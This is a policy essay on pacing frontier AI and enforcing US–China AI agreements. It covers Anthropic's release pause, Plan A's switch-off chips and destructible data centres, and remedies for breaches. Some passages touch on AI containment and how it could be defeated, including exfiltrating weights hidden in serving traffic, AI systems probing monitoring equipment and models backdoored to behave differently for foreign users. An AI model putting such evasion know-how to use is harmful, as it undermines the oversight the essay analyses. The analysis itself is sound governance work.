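Anthropic's decisions of November 2026 show how much depends on a company's internal use of its models. The company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). It also delayed pretraining, the long initial training run, of its next model by at least six weeks. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before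 using it for research on more capable AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes that the law require a similar wait. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) puts that legal wait at perhaps 60 to 90 days. These steps weren't retaliation either. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay, and he still rejects a full pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

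The AI Futures Project used its model of AI progress to estimate what such restrictions would achieve (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate the effect on when superintelligence would arrive.

| Restriction | Lifland's median estimate | Gould and Bostock: delay to superintelligence |
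|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late while research continues | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later | Not estimated |
| 14-day wait before every new model helps with research | AI research becomes fully automated about 2 weeks later, and nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later | 37 days |
| 60 to 90-day wait before every new model helps with research | The same two milestones come about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

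Delaying pretraining by six weeks yields a delay of only 2 to 3 days, about 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks, probably because researchers keep improving their methods in the meantime and the run starts from a better point. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay. The waits have more effect because they apply again to every new model. Even so, Häggström (2026) criticizes the 14-day version in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models remain once AI systems are improving themselves. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days. Gould and Bostock's 37 days is less than half of that because research continues with the previous model during each wait.

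Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is measuring the effect on competition between companies, while Lifland is measuring the effect on the date when anyone builds a dangerous model. A company whose next model comes out six weeks late might well lose its place in the market, but that date hardly changes. For a state choosing a reply, Lifland's measure is usually the important one. All these estimates have wide uncertainty and depend on one group's model, so the two sets of figures don't confirm each other.

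If the estimates are roughly right, they have two implications for the graded list. A state that delays a prepared training run by six weeks to negotiate loses very little, provided its research continues. Limiting internal use slows a developer more than delaying one run does, but it is harder for outsiders to observe.

The November delay was also hard for outsiders to verify. A commenter under *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and moved on to later tuning, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause. After earlier slowdowns, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler had told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed predictable, verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions.

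Amodei wants the law to require evaluators with access like that of employees, who could check both a halt in training and a limit on internal use. Annawang's auditors could do part of this by tracking the waiting period, which would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. But a company takes a much smaller risk by admitting an American nonprofit than a government does by admitting experts from its main rival.

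### Stolen and published weights

A state that trains a model and withholds it gives thieves another target. Anthropic's main reasons for the November delay were to improve the security of its weights and the alignment of its next model, and Amodei wrote that the company wanted a higher standard than it had at the time. If a leading developer had reason to wait for better security, a government that rushed to train a matching model would have even more reason to worry.

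If thieves have a 2 percent chance of success each year, as in the earlier example, they have almost a 10 percent chance over five years. Keeping the model offline should lower that risk, but the state would also need to be able to deploy it quickly, so some people must know where the files are and be able to load them. If the violator stole the withheld model, it would gain a second one at its rival's expense.

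Publishing weights is even less suitable as a reversible response. A government might want to publish a withheld model so that everyone could use it to defend their systems. It could later stop distributing the files, but it could not remove the copies people had already downloaded. A developer can withdraw a release to selected users only if it runs the model itself and the users never receive the weights.

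The same fact limits what China could do by suspending access. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, reports that Airbnb uses a model from the Chinese company Alibaba for customer service, and that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models. Beijing can't take those models away, because American firms can run the files on their own machines, so it could only withhold better ones. MacCarthy also writes that China is moving toward a rule requiring its most capable models to stay closed. Such a rule would let Beijing cut off access to those models, which it mostly can't do now.

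### Whether a mild reply deters

Most of these replies hurt the violator less than a matching training run would, but they can still be useful because a state can keep them up for much longer. In the earlier game, a violator immediately gained 2 points, suffered one round of matched punishment, and kept a model worth *g* points in every later round. At *d* = 0.9, the breach left the violator better off if *g* exceeded about 0.09.

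Suppose the injured state instead withholds something worth *c* points per round, beginning in the round after the breach and continuing for as long as the violator keeps its advantage. To keep things simple, let *g* begin in that round too. The violator's net gain is then

2 + (g − c) × d/(1 − d), which is 2 + 9(g − c) at d = 0.9.

The breach leaves the state that commits it no better off if *c* is at least *g* + 0.22. A loss of 0.5 points per round, one sixth of what a state gets from mutual compliance, would deter a breach with a *g* of up to 0.28. That is about three times the limit for one round of matched punishment.

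The result depends on how long the injured state withholds access. If it restores access after five rounds, the violator loses only 1.8 points in total, less than its immediate gain of 2, so the violator would benefit from the breach even if the model had no lasting value. A mild reply that ends as soon as the training ends is therefore weaker than a matched response, and a violator could wait for it to finish.

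International law allows countermeasures to continue after a breach has stopped, until the violator has also made reparation, provided they remain proportionate. The International Law Commission points out that a state could otherwise escape them just by stopping, however serious the breach had been. After a prohibited training run ends, access could therefore stay suspended while the violator still holds the model and has not made reparation. The violator also needs a realistic way to end the suspension, or it has no reason to cooperate.

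### Who loses more

The condition that *c* must exceed *g* + 0.22 is currently hard to meet between the United States and China. American AI companies officially don't serve users in China, so Washington has little formal access left to suspend. MacCarthy reports that Chinese researchers and companies nevertheless use American models through proxies abroad. A crackdown on proxies would reduce this access, but companies would have to check their users much more closely. It would also be harder to time as a response to a breach, because companies have commercial and security reasons to block proxies anyway.

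Chinese authorities are reducing this dependence. They have told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing security flaws that they say allow American surveillance. A government that planned a breach would have a further reason to reduce its dependence beforehand.

Each suspension of access also hurts the responder. MacCarthy argues that the June order revealed an effective "kill switch" in American models, and that other countries will now be reluctant to give up Chinese models when American ones might be cut off overnight. Even a customer in Brazil or India with no stake in a dispute over a training run could want a supplier that won't suspend access because of it. If enough customers leave, suspending access costs the United States export income while doing little harm to the violator.

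A responder that holds back its own research has an even clearer problem, because whoever continues while others pause "could inherit the lead", according to Anthropic's June 2026 report on AI that builds its own successors, as quoted by Goldstein. An account from Fudan University highlights the report's point that a laboratory that stops alone falls behind without making the world safer. Developers do sometimes stop alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its training after the breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But OpenAI was responding to its own security failure, and such a pause puts no pressure on a rival.

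An agreement could provide access that the other side would not want to lose. *Before parity* suggests that the United States offer important Chinese companies tightly controlled use of Mythos to test their own software, in exchange for Chinese restraint. Washington could suspend this access within a day and restore it just as fast, and the companies would notice immediately. The threat of suspension would be strongest at the beginning, when the companies' software still had many undiscovered flaws, and would weaken as they fixed them, unless new models kept finding more.

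## Computing power that can be switched off if the agreement fails

Suspending access to AI services leaves a violator with its new model. But the model is useless without chips to run it, and two states could arrange their data centres so that each needs the other's consent to keep its own running. If one state broke the agreement, the other could then take away part of the violator's gain by withdrawing consent, though it could not take back the model's weights.

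### Chips that depend on the rival

The most detailed proposal of this kind is part of Plan A, a year-by-year scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026). In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. From about 2030 they hold back new algorithms but keep building data centres, so models improve mainly because developers have more compute. The two governments jointly raise a ceiling on capability, and in the mid-2030s they pause at models about as capable as the best human experts.

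If this agreement collapsed, a race would start with far more chips than the states had in 2029. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, co-author Daniel Kokotajlo says that both sides should then return roughly to where they stood before the deal. This would require taking the data centres built since the deal out of use, and he describes two ways to arrange this.

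One way to make computing power possible to switch off is to design new chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a code from the rival government. The other is to put new data centres where the rival can reach them. The United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada, so that each could seize the other's centres without firing missiles at its home territory. Kokotajlo recommends both methods. He considers the codes bloodless but worries that someone might hack them, and he considers the siting crude but hard to cheat.

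The cryptography for such a code is standard. The chip generates a new random number for each code and sends it to the rival. The rival adds an expiry limit and signs both with a secret key, and the chip checks the signature against a public key built into it. An operator can't forge the signature or reuse an old message, because the random number has changed. The limit could be a number of operations instead of a date, so that an operator couldn't extend it by slowing the chip's clock. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would use up an allowance of 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations in a day. The weak point is physical, because someone who opens the chip and disables the check can run it without a signed message.

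The states must also know where the chips are. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the states could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, most of them because they are in data centres too large to hide and the rest through customer records. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, chip factories and their customers would have to register and submit to inspections, and customers would need permission to resell chips.

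### What would happen after a breach

Suppose the United States starts a forbidden research surge at its centres in Mongolia, with AI systems improving their successors as fast as they can. Under Plan A the logs of research clusters are public, so China and rival companies should notice quickly. China would first demand that American regulators stop the surge. If they refused, China could apply ordinary pressure such as tariffs. Kokotajlo expects governments to settle the less frightening disputes this way.

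If China saw the surge as a grave threat, it would stop sending codes and move to seize or destroy the centres. Kokotajlo expects the staff would wreck their own chips to keep them out of enemy hands. The United States would presumably move to seize or destroy China's centres in Canada too. Each state would then fall back on a reserve of chips that its rival can't reach.

According to Davidson's critique of the plan, Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, this reserve matches what each country had before the deal.

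| | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all compute in 2040 | 35% | 20% | 45% |
| Share of the reserve | 80% | 8% | 12% |

The American advantage over China would return to ten to one, from less than two to one. If total compute had grown 10,000-fold since the deal, the United States would keep about 1/4,400 of its 2040 compute and China about 1/25,000. A violator that had copied its new model in time could still run it on the reserve, but in far fewer copies.

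The old balance would return only in hardware. Because Plan A makes algorithms public, China would have caught up in methods, and probably in chip technology, and it would keep both. Davidson worries that this could leave China dominant, especially if the agreement failed and nobody destroyed the chips. From the United States' point of view, the agreement itself would then have given its rival a lasting gain, even if China had never cheated.

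### How fast a race would be after a collapse

Davidson's main objection is about speed. In Plan A, the world's compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, or about 100-fold in total. One more year at that rate and six years of about 1.6-fold growth multiply it by roughly another 100 by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an AI-driven research surge about five times as fast. The growth by 2033 would therefore make a surge about 25 times as fast, and the growth by 2040 would make it about 625 times as fast, which Davidson rounds to 600.

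The table applies this rule to a surge that would have taken a year in 2030. For comparison, it also uses Gan's milder assumption that quadrupling compute doubles the pace of research.

| Year of collapse | Growth in compute | Length of surge, fivefold rule | Length of surge, Gan's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100-fold | 15 days | 37 days |
| 2040 | 10,000-fold | 14 hours | 3.7 days |

Kokotajlo suggests that what would take a year in 2029 might take a month in 2033, which is close to Gan's rule. The figure for 2040 is less certain because the AI Futures Project gives a range of 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year for the later period. That range alone puts the speed-up between about 240 and 1,600 times.

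Both rules also ignore the minimum time that each generation of models takes. If that minimum is a week, a surge through ten generations lasts at least ten weeks, so a year of progress in 14 hours seems unlikely. But even ten weeks would give a government little time to detect a surge, decide what to do and act.

Algorithms would accumulate as well. Under the agreement, developers could study new methods but would have to publish them, and its governing body would decide which were too dangerous to use. A violator could adopt all the banned methods almost at once.

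How much this matters depends on how dangerous a race would have been without the agreement. Davidson notes that if a race was already 99 percent likely to end in extinction, making it 100 times faster can't make things much worse. But if the risk was 10 percent because a shortage of compute would have prevented a surge, the extra chips could cause the surge that the agreement was meant to stop.

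The fivefold rule helps the plan in the case of hidden chips, because it implies that a secret project with little compute would progress slowly. A comment under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, apparently from the team behind the plan, puts a secret project's compute at about a thirtieth of what the leading laboratories had before the deal. By the rule, the project would need about 11 years for a surge that would have taken those laboratories one. Astral Codex Ten similarly reports an estimate of more than a decade. Kokotajlo adds that anyone who thinks a hidden project could succeed in two years should expect today's leading laboratories to need only months, and should be even more alarmed about the present race.

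### Detecting a surge and stopping it in time

Detection would have to be very fast. To have a 90 percent chance of catching a 15-day surge before it ends, inspectors would need an average detection time of about six days, assuming they find surges at a constant average rate. For a 14-hour surge, they would need an average of about six hours, and in both cases they would leave almost no time to respond.

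Kokotajlo's answer is to let anyone read the research logs as they appear. Monthly audits would give a violator a month to work between visits, and a small team of auditors might not recognise dangerous research that looks like safety work. This is a good answer if nobody has falsified the logs. Davidson expects a violator to attack the monitoring equipment first, possibly with millions of expert-level AI systems searching for flaws in it. He proposes that AI systems everywhere have safeguards against such work, though he acknowledges that people strengthening the equipment also need to study its weaknesses.

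A violator would also copy its weights and new methods out of the data centre throughout the surge, so that it still had them after losing the chips. The data centres in Plan A have network connections so slow that copying the weights out would take decades, and guards search people for storage devices. These precautions are meant to contain AI systems, and would stop the data centre's owner only if someone else controlled the network connections and the guards.

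Slow connections also suit research better than business. A centre that served a million users at once, sending each 50 tokens a second at about 4 bytes per token, would send 200 megabytes a second. If an operator could hide the weights of a 10-terabyte model in 1 percent of this traffic, copying them out would take about two months. A two-week surge would be over by then, but a violator could copy the weights faster by serving fewer customers and using the freed bandwidth.

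Rivals must also be able to destroy data centres quickly. Davidson imagines a violator secretly disabling the shutdown controls, disrupting its rival's forces and flying in troops to defend its centres. He suggests keeping each country's military well away from its own data centres. A third power would complicate the arrangement. If Europe's centres were split between sites that only the United States could reach and sites that only China could reach, the United States would have to trust China to stop a European surge, and China and Europe might cheat together.

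The host countries might not agree either. In Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, one critic, Kyle Corbitt, can't imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres there. Kokotajlo isn't committed to Canada, and thinks many countries would welcome the money and the influence that would come from also being able to destroy the centres on their soil.

### Whether a state would carry out the threat

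Davidson is most concerned that the injured state may be unwilling to retaliate. Under nuclear deterrence, each side refrains from attacking because the other would strike back. In Plan A, the same fear discourages the injured state from destroying the violator's chips, because it would then lose its own chips.

The choice can be written as a simple condition. Let *p* be the chance that the surge ends in disaster for the injured state if nobody stops it, and *p*′ the chance that remains after the chips are gone. If *V* is the value of what a disaster would cost and *L* the loss from mutual destruction, the injured state gains from acting only if

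(p − p′)V > L.

Suppose destroying the chips would cut the risk from 40 to 15 percent. Some risk would remain because the violator may have copied its model. Destroying them is then worthwhile if the loss from doing so is less than a quarter of *V*.

That seems achievable in the first years. Later, much more of the economy would run on AI, and Davidson argues that the states would also have to destroy chip factories and automated industry, which would be most of the physical economy, because a violator could otherwise rebuild quickly. He points out that the chipmaker Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against export controls, which cost it far less than this destruction would. The injured state also might not improve its position in the race. If China destroyed everyone's new chips, its share of the remaining compute would fall, and the United States would still have its copied models.

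Kokotajlo agrees that the losses would be huge and says this is intentional. A government that could delete its rival's chips at little loss to itself might do it over a tariff. He wants a last resort that states use only against something worse, and expects milder disputes to end in bargaining. He concedes that other governments might back down and let a surge proceed if it seemed only moderately risky, but argues that the risk would by assumption be moderate, and that the world would have had several extra years to prepare.

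This reply assumes that governments judge the danger correctly. Kokotajlo calls mistakes by regulators his team's number one concern. An unsure government may also take a few days to decide, which could be too long by Davidson's numbers. The willingness problem and the speed problem both get worse as compute grows, though a faster surge might frighten governments more and so raise *p*.

Davidson suggests that, late in the agreement, highly reliable AI systems could bomb data centres without a human decision when they detect a violation. False alarms make this hard to accept. Even at the low error rate in the earlier example, one in 380 reviews, the chance of at least one false alarm over ten years would be 19 percent, and a single mistake could destroy much of both economies.

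The AI Futures Project doesn't present the plan as finished or likely. In *Plan A*, a list of suggestions published the day after the scenario, Larsen (2026) called for more research on whether the plan was feasible and desirable. According to 80,000 Hours, the group gives Plan A or something like it a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if it does happen.

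States can also threaten each other's data centres without an agreement. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that they should, and called the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage, so capable states would probably threaten to sabotage any project they thought endangered their survival. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* sets out the case that this would slow development and keep any one country from dominating. Wildeford disagrees in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, reported in September that a former national security adviser had called for considering strikes on Chinese data centres.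 Such strikes would hit a nuclear power's own territory, a danger that sites in Mongolia and Canada are meant to avoid.

### Holding back hardware instead

Under Davidson's alternative, states would ban new data centres and chip factories and let capability rise slowly through better software. If the agreement then collapsed, a violator would first have to spend months building the extra hardware.

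Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable variant but gives several reasons for preferring hardware. States can reverse growth in hardware by destroying data centres, but they can't uninvent an algorithm. He also suspects that larger models of a familiar kind are less likely to escape human control than models built on new principles. Extra compute could also allow developers to use safer but less efficient methods. For example, many current models reason in text that people can read, but future ones might reason more efficiently in numbers that people can't interpret. Even if readable reasoning took ten times the compute, a world with plenty of chips could still use it.

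Davidson accepts that growth through hardware is probably safer while the agreement holds. Software also leaks more easily to secret projects. States could reduce these leaks by improving security, favouring algorithms that work only at large scale, and matching software to chips so closely that it runs badly on anything else.

He argues for starting with software because it keeps options open. If states find that they can't trust the new software, they can build more chips. If they start with hardware and find that they can't monitor or destroy it reliably, they would have to demolish enormously valuable data centres, which few governments would do. He is persuasive about the order of steps, but he overlooks the retained gain, since states that chose software first and regretted it could never take back the algorithms.

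A commenter under the AI Futures Project's launch post prefers a similar plan, in which tight limits on chip supply would themselves slow research on algorithms, and thinks it might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. This could work well if new algorithms need large experiments. If they don't, capability would keep rising in a form that nobody can switch off.

### Licences that lapse and chips that enforce rules

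The permission codes in Plan A could also work without any threat of destruction. A chip would run on a licence that lasts a day or a week, and the rival would renew it as long as the chip's owner complied with the agreement. Letting the licence lapse would switch the chip off without damaging it, so the rival could reverse the shutdown an hour later by renewing the licence.

A government can also stop the chips while it is still deciding how to respond, by leaving their licence unrenewed, and restart them if the evidence turns out to be weak. If it plans to bomb a data centre instead, every day of deliberation helps the violator.

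A daily licence would let a violator keep running for at most a day after the rival refuses to renew it, which is a small part of a 15-day surge but longer than a 14-hour one. Hourly licences would be safer against a fast surge, but any failure in the network delivering them could stop hospitals' and banks' AI systems along with the research.

A chip could instead enforce agreed rules itself. It might count the operations in each training run and halt the run once the cluster's total reached 10²⁷. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) compare two kinds of agreement. Under verification-based agreements, chips produce trustworthy evidence of what they have done, and governments decide how to respond. Under rule-based agreements, chips apply the rules automatically, and the parties change them through signed updates. Using game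 theory, they find that agreements covering all AI-relevant chips could be stable under what they consider reasonable assumptions about states' preferences and catastrophic risks.

| Design | What stops a breach | What the rival must do | Can both sides return to normal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification only | Fear of the reply | Detect the breach, decide and respond | It depends on the reply |
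| Lapsing licence | The chips stop when it expires | Detect the breach and decline to renew | Yes, within hours |
| Rules enforced by chips | The chips refuse the forbidden job | Nothing, unless someone defeats the controls | Yes, because permitted work never stopped |
| Destruction | The violator loses its chips | Detect the breach, decide and reach the site | No, both must rebuild |

Verification alone leaves each state free to break the limit whenever it likes, so stability depends on a credible threat to respond, with all the problems of matched responses. If controls on the chips enforce the limit, a violator must first defeat them on many thousands of chips, which takes time and may leave traces. With Gan's payoffs, inspectors deter a 15-day surge if they take no more than 38 days on average to detect it. If disabling the controls took another three months, and inspectors would notice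 that work as readily as the surge, they could take about nine months on average and still deter the violation. The extra time would help inspectors under any payoffs.

Enforced rules require more trust at the start. A government has to accept that it won't fully control its own chips and can't change the rules alone. The parties must also decide what happens if they can't agree on an update. If the old rules continue, better algorithms will gradually weaken them. If the chips stop instead, either side can disrupt the other's economy by refusing to agree.

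If an accusation is false, switching chips off does far less harm than destroying them. Two false alarms in five years that each stopped the chips for a week would reduce their operating time by less than 1 percent. A government might use so mild a measure too freely, for instance in a trade dispute. But if each side holds the other's licences, its rival can respond by stopping the same number of chips for the same number of days. That response would be proportionate and easy to withdraw, and it would give neither side any new capability.

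Switching off controlled chips does not remove a model that a violator has already copied to chips without controls. The reserve in Plan A consists of chips without controls, so a state with a large reserve could keep using its forbidden model after its licences lapsed. A smaller reserve would make the gain easier to revoke, but it would also leave each state more exposed to a rival that switched off that state's chips without cause.

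## Remedies that fall on the violator, compared on one breach

If a state's chips have stopped because its rival let their licences lapse, that state needs to know what it must do to restart them. It can't undo a training run, but it can compensate for one by giving up later runs, accepting a lower ceiling or closer inspection, or sharing the forbidden model or the methods behind it. The injured state can then improve its position without also breaking the limit.

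The following case and its numbers are invented. Two states have equally good methods, and each may carry out one training run of at most 10²⁶ FLOP every six months. One state secretly trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in place of a permitted run. Its rival trains a permitted model at the same time and discovers the violation two months after the violator's run ends. Months below are counted from the end of that run.

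The limit on the number of runs matters because, under a ceiling on size alone, a state that skipped two runs as repayment could do two more later. The agreement must also count total operations. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that a threshold can limit processing speed instead, but a speed limit would not show how much compute a state had used over a year.

### Giving up later runs

The excess is 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the obvious remedy is for the violator to skip its runs in months 6 and 12. By then each state will have used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

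But the violator gives up very little by skipping two runs. If the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a permitted run in month 6 would produce a model as good as one trained with 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the time of the breach. A run in month 12 would match one trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Neither would beat the model the violator already has, and the violator will also have led its rival for a whole year.

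That year costs the rival more if the lead compounds. Suppose the violator's head start, counted in operations, grows by 5 percent a month because its better model speeds up its research. The excess then behaves like a debt with interest:

debt after *t* months = 2 × 10²⁶ × 1.05^*t*.

After 12 months the debt is 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a single repayment then would need an 80 percent surcharge. If the violator instead skips runs as they come due, it has to skip four to clear the debt.

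| Month | Debt before the skipped run (10²⁶ FLOP) | Given up | Debt left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.68 | 1.00 | 1.68 |
| 12 | 2.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 18 | 1.68 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 24 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0 |

The total is 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which means a surcharge of about 95 percent. If each state could carry out only one run a year, the violator would never clear the debt, because interest in the first year would be 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than the 10²⁶ it could give up.

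If the violator skips four runs, the injured state draws level in month 12 and leads from month 18 until the violator resumes full-sized runs in month 30. This lead roughly mirrors the violator's lead in the first year. Whether a lead in the third year makes up for one in the first depends on what the violator did with its early advantage.

The 5 percent is a monthly rate after subtracting the effect of better methods, which favour the injured state because an operation the violator gives up a year later would have achieved three times as much. That improvement is about 10 percent a month, so late repayment needs a surcharge only if the head start grows faster than that. A net 5 percent implies that it grows by about 15 percent a month. If it grows by less than 10 percent, or shrinks through diffusion, this method gives a surcharge of zero, although the violator would still have spent a year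 in the lead. Nobody knows the right rate, so the parties would have to negotiate one before any breach.

The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases included a fixed surcharge. Under the compliance procedures in UNFCCC (2005), a document of the UN climate convention, an enforcement branch could deduct 1.3 times a country's excess emissions from its allowance for the next period. At a growth rate of 5 percent a month, a 30 percent surcharge would cover a little over five months of growth. The deduction also required the country to stay in the treaty. Canada, whose emissions were well above its target, withdrew in 2012 before any deduction could take effect.

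The AI Futures Project's Plan A includes something like an allowance that a state could surrender. According to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), the plan would cap the production of compute and robots and sell permits that companies could trade freely. A violator could hand back some of its permits, but if it could then buy replacements on the market, it would in effect be paying a fine.

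### A lower ceiling or closer inspection

Halving the violator's ceiling for four runs also returns 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A government might accept this more readily than a complete halt, because its developers could keep working. At half the ceiling, a permitted run would first match the forbidden model in about month 20, instead of month 12 at the full ceiling.

The violator could get around a lower ceiling by distilling the forbidden model into its smaller permitted ones. Inspectors would therefore have to examine the training data as well as count FLOP. Scher and colleagues would require this for all medium-sized runs. They would require the developer to report its code and data in advance, and US and Chinese inspectors to approve the run in writing at the training site. Even so, inspectors might not recognise text generated by a model they had never seen.

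Closer inspection makes a second breach harder and gives the injured state some reason to trust the violator again, but it does not restore the balance alone. The violator has to let its rival see more of its research, and it may refuse if it thinks its rival mainly wants its secrets. Inspection is easy to withdraw, though the inspectors will remember what they saw.

### What the MIRI draft provides

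The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sets out in detail how to handle a suspected violation. It would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the ceiling in the invented case. It presumes that any unauthorised development beyond its limits aims at superintelligence. A party that discovers a run above the limit must report it and halt it if it is still running, and the run may resume only with a joint technical body's approval. That body can also pause a declared run if the model shows worrying abilities or behaviour.

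Halting a training run is not a remedy once the run has finished. For violations in general, the draft's governing council can require more monitoring or restrictions, make the violator give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. It can also recommend "protective actions", which range from sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware. The list does not cover repayment or what should happen to a finished model.

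Protective actions must stop once the coalition certifies that the forbidden activities have ceased. In the hypothetical case, training ended two months before anyone discovered it, so the violator could argue that there was nothing left to stop. This condition suits a breach that is an ongoing activity, but here most of the gain is in the finished model.

The council would start with two members, the United States and China, and decide by consensus, so either could block a finding against itself. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (If Anyone Builds It), had a council of 15 that decided most matters by majority. Majority voting would remove the accused state's veto, but the United States and China would have to accept that other countries could outvote them.

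Under the newer draft, a state can take protective actions on credible evidence before the council reviews them. The accused state's veto would therefore block the council's milder remedies but not these actions, which are the most dangerous remedy. Except in an emergency, states are expected to try measures such as ordinary sanctions first. The accused state's rival could still impose those by itself, but they are a weak substitute for an agreed penalty of known size.

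### Sharing the model or its methods

The violator could restore parity within days by giving its rival a copy of the forbidden weights. The rival would not have to train anything, and nobody would have to prove that a copy had been deleted. The transfer would still not make up for the months in which only the violator had the model, or for any software flaws the violator had already found with it.

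Sharing the weights, like a matching run, permanently gives a second government the forbidden capability. If the agreement has other members, they then trail two governments instead of one. A government that wanted a stronger model might welcome a rival's breach, since it would get the model without paying for the training or taking the blame.

The injured state would also have to trust the files. The violator might hand over a weaker version, or one trained to behave differently when a foreign government uses it. Training records would help detect this if inspectors could verify them. After a false alarm, an innocent state has no forbidden model to hand over, and its denial looks like a refusal. If it gives up a lawful model to end the dispute, it can't get its secrets back.

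The MIRI draft would give parties access to models they had not trained only if the owner agreed, though the technical body could test models from declared runs at its own facilities or in monitored data centres. An agreement could extend these tests to a forbidden model. The injured state would then learn what the model could do, and might use it under supervision to look for flaws in its own software, without receiving the weights. This would restore less of the balance than sharing the weights, but would be much easier to stop.

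Sharing only the methods spreads less capability at first. The injured state would still need a forbidden run to build an equal model, but it could use the methods to improve its permitted runs. Plan A would share methods permanently instead of waiting for a breach. Planned Obsolescence, a blog whose author works at METR, describes Plan A's "total research transparency" as letting everyone see almost anything an AI researcher can see, including code and designs. Anyone could also run the same experiments, but the weights would stay secure, even from the researchers.

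If research is already public, a violator has fewer secret methods to gain from, and its rival can learn the published methods without its consent. But a hidden project could also use the published research to start its forbidden run with the best methods available. The blog points out that companies would lose most of the value of their intellectual property and that the United States would give up much of its lead over China. Its author expects governments will probably have to settle for a more limited system based on outside auditors.

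### Five replies to the same breach

The table compares sharing and repayment with three replies by the injured state. The scores are rough judgements, and times count from discovery in month 2. The matching run uses 30,000 chips that each deliver 10¹⁵ operations a second.

| Reply | Balance restored | Time to effect | What remains after withdrawal | Total capability added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
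| Matching run | High, if the lead has not grown | About 4 months | A second forbidden model and the know-how | High: another run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Change in deployment | Low to medium | Days to weeks | Repaired software and saved outputs | Low: no new weights |
| Suspended compute licences | Medium, or low if the violator has many unlicensed chips | Up to a day with daily licences | The violator still has its model, and the responder has gained nothing | None |
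| Repayment of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Low at first, high in month 12 | 4 months to the first skipped run, 10 months to equal models | The violator can make up skipped runs later, but not the lost time | None, and less training in total |
| Sharing the weights | High | Days | A permanent copy in a second state | Medium: no new training, but a second owner |

The two replies that restore the balance fastest leave a second state with the forbidden model. Both are poor choices if the limit is meant to keep such models rare, but sharing is somewhat better because it requires no new run and the injured state learns less about how to do one.

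Suspension and repayment work better together than separately. Suspending licences is fast but takes back none of the violator's gain. Repayment takes back some of it, but slowly and only if the violator agrees. The injured state could suspend the licences when it confirms the breach and restore a quarter of them each time the violator skips a run. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) similarly proposes revoking compute licences, or making chips deactivate themselves through a cap on operations, when a state exceeds its threshold.

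A violator is much less likely to make up for its breach if other parties can't control its chips. Finke assumes that no party can switch off another's infrastructure, so states would comply mainly to protect their reputations. A violator would then give up the next four runs only if it valued its reputation and the agreement more than those runs.

### What to settle before a breach

Plan A leaves most of these questions to bargaining. In one episode of its scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to keep learning after release, and American regulators want it banned. The two presidents threaten and shout at each other until Xi agrees to a mutual ban. A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan objects that it has no procedure for settling disputes short of destroying each other's compute, and that governments would hesitate to sign such a deal. A co-author replied that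 the team had debated how much structure to impose, and that transparency with case-by-case bargaining would still be better than the present situation. That may be true, but the objection is strong when a few months' delay lets the violator's lead grow.

An AI breach gives no signal as clear as a missile launch on radar, so the parties need an evidence standard. They could require more evidence for replies that do more harm. In the earlier example, real breaches are rare and inspectors make errors, so a single positive finding has only a 14 percent chance of being right. A second independent finding raises this to 72 percent, and a third to 98 percent. One finding would justify questions and perhaps a brief, partial suspension of licences, but hardly two years of repayment.

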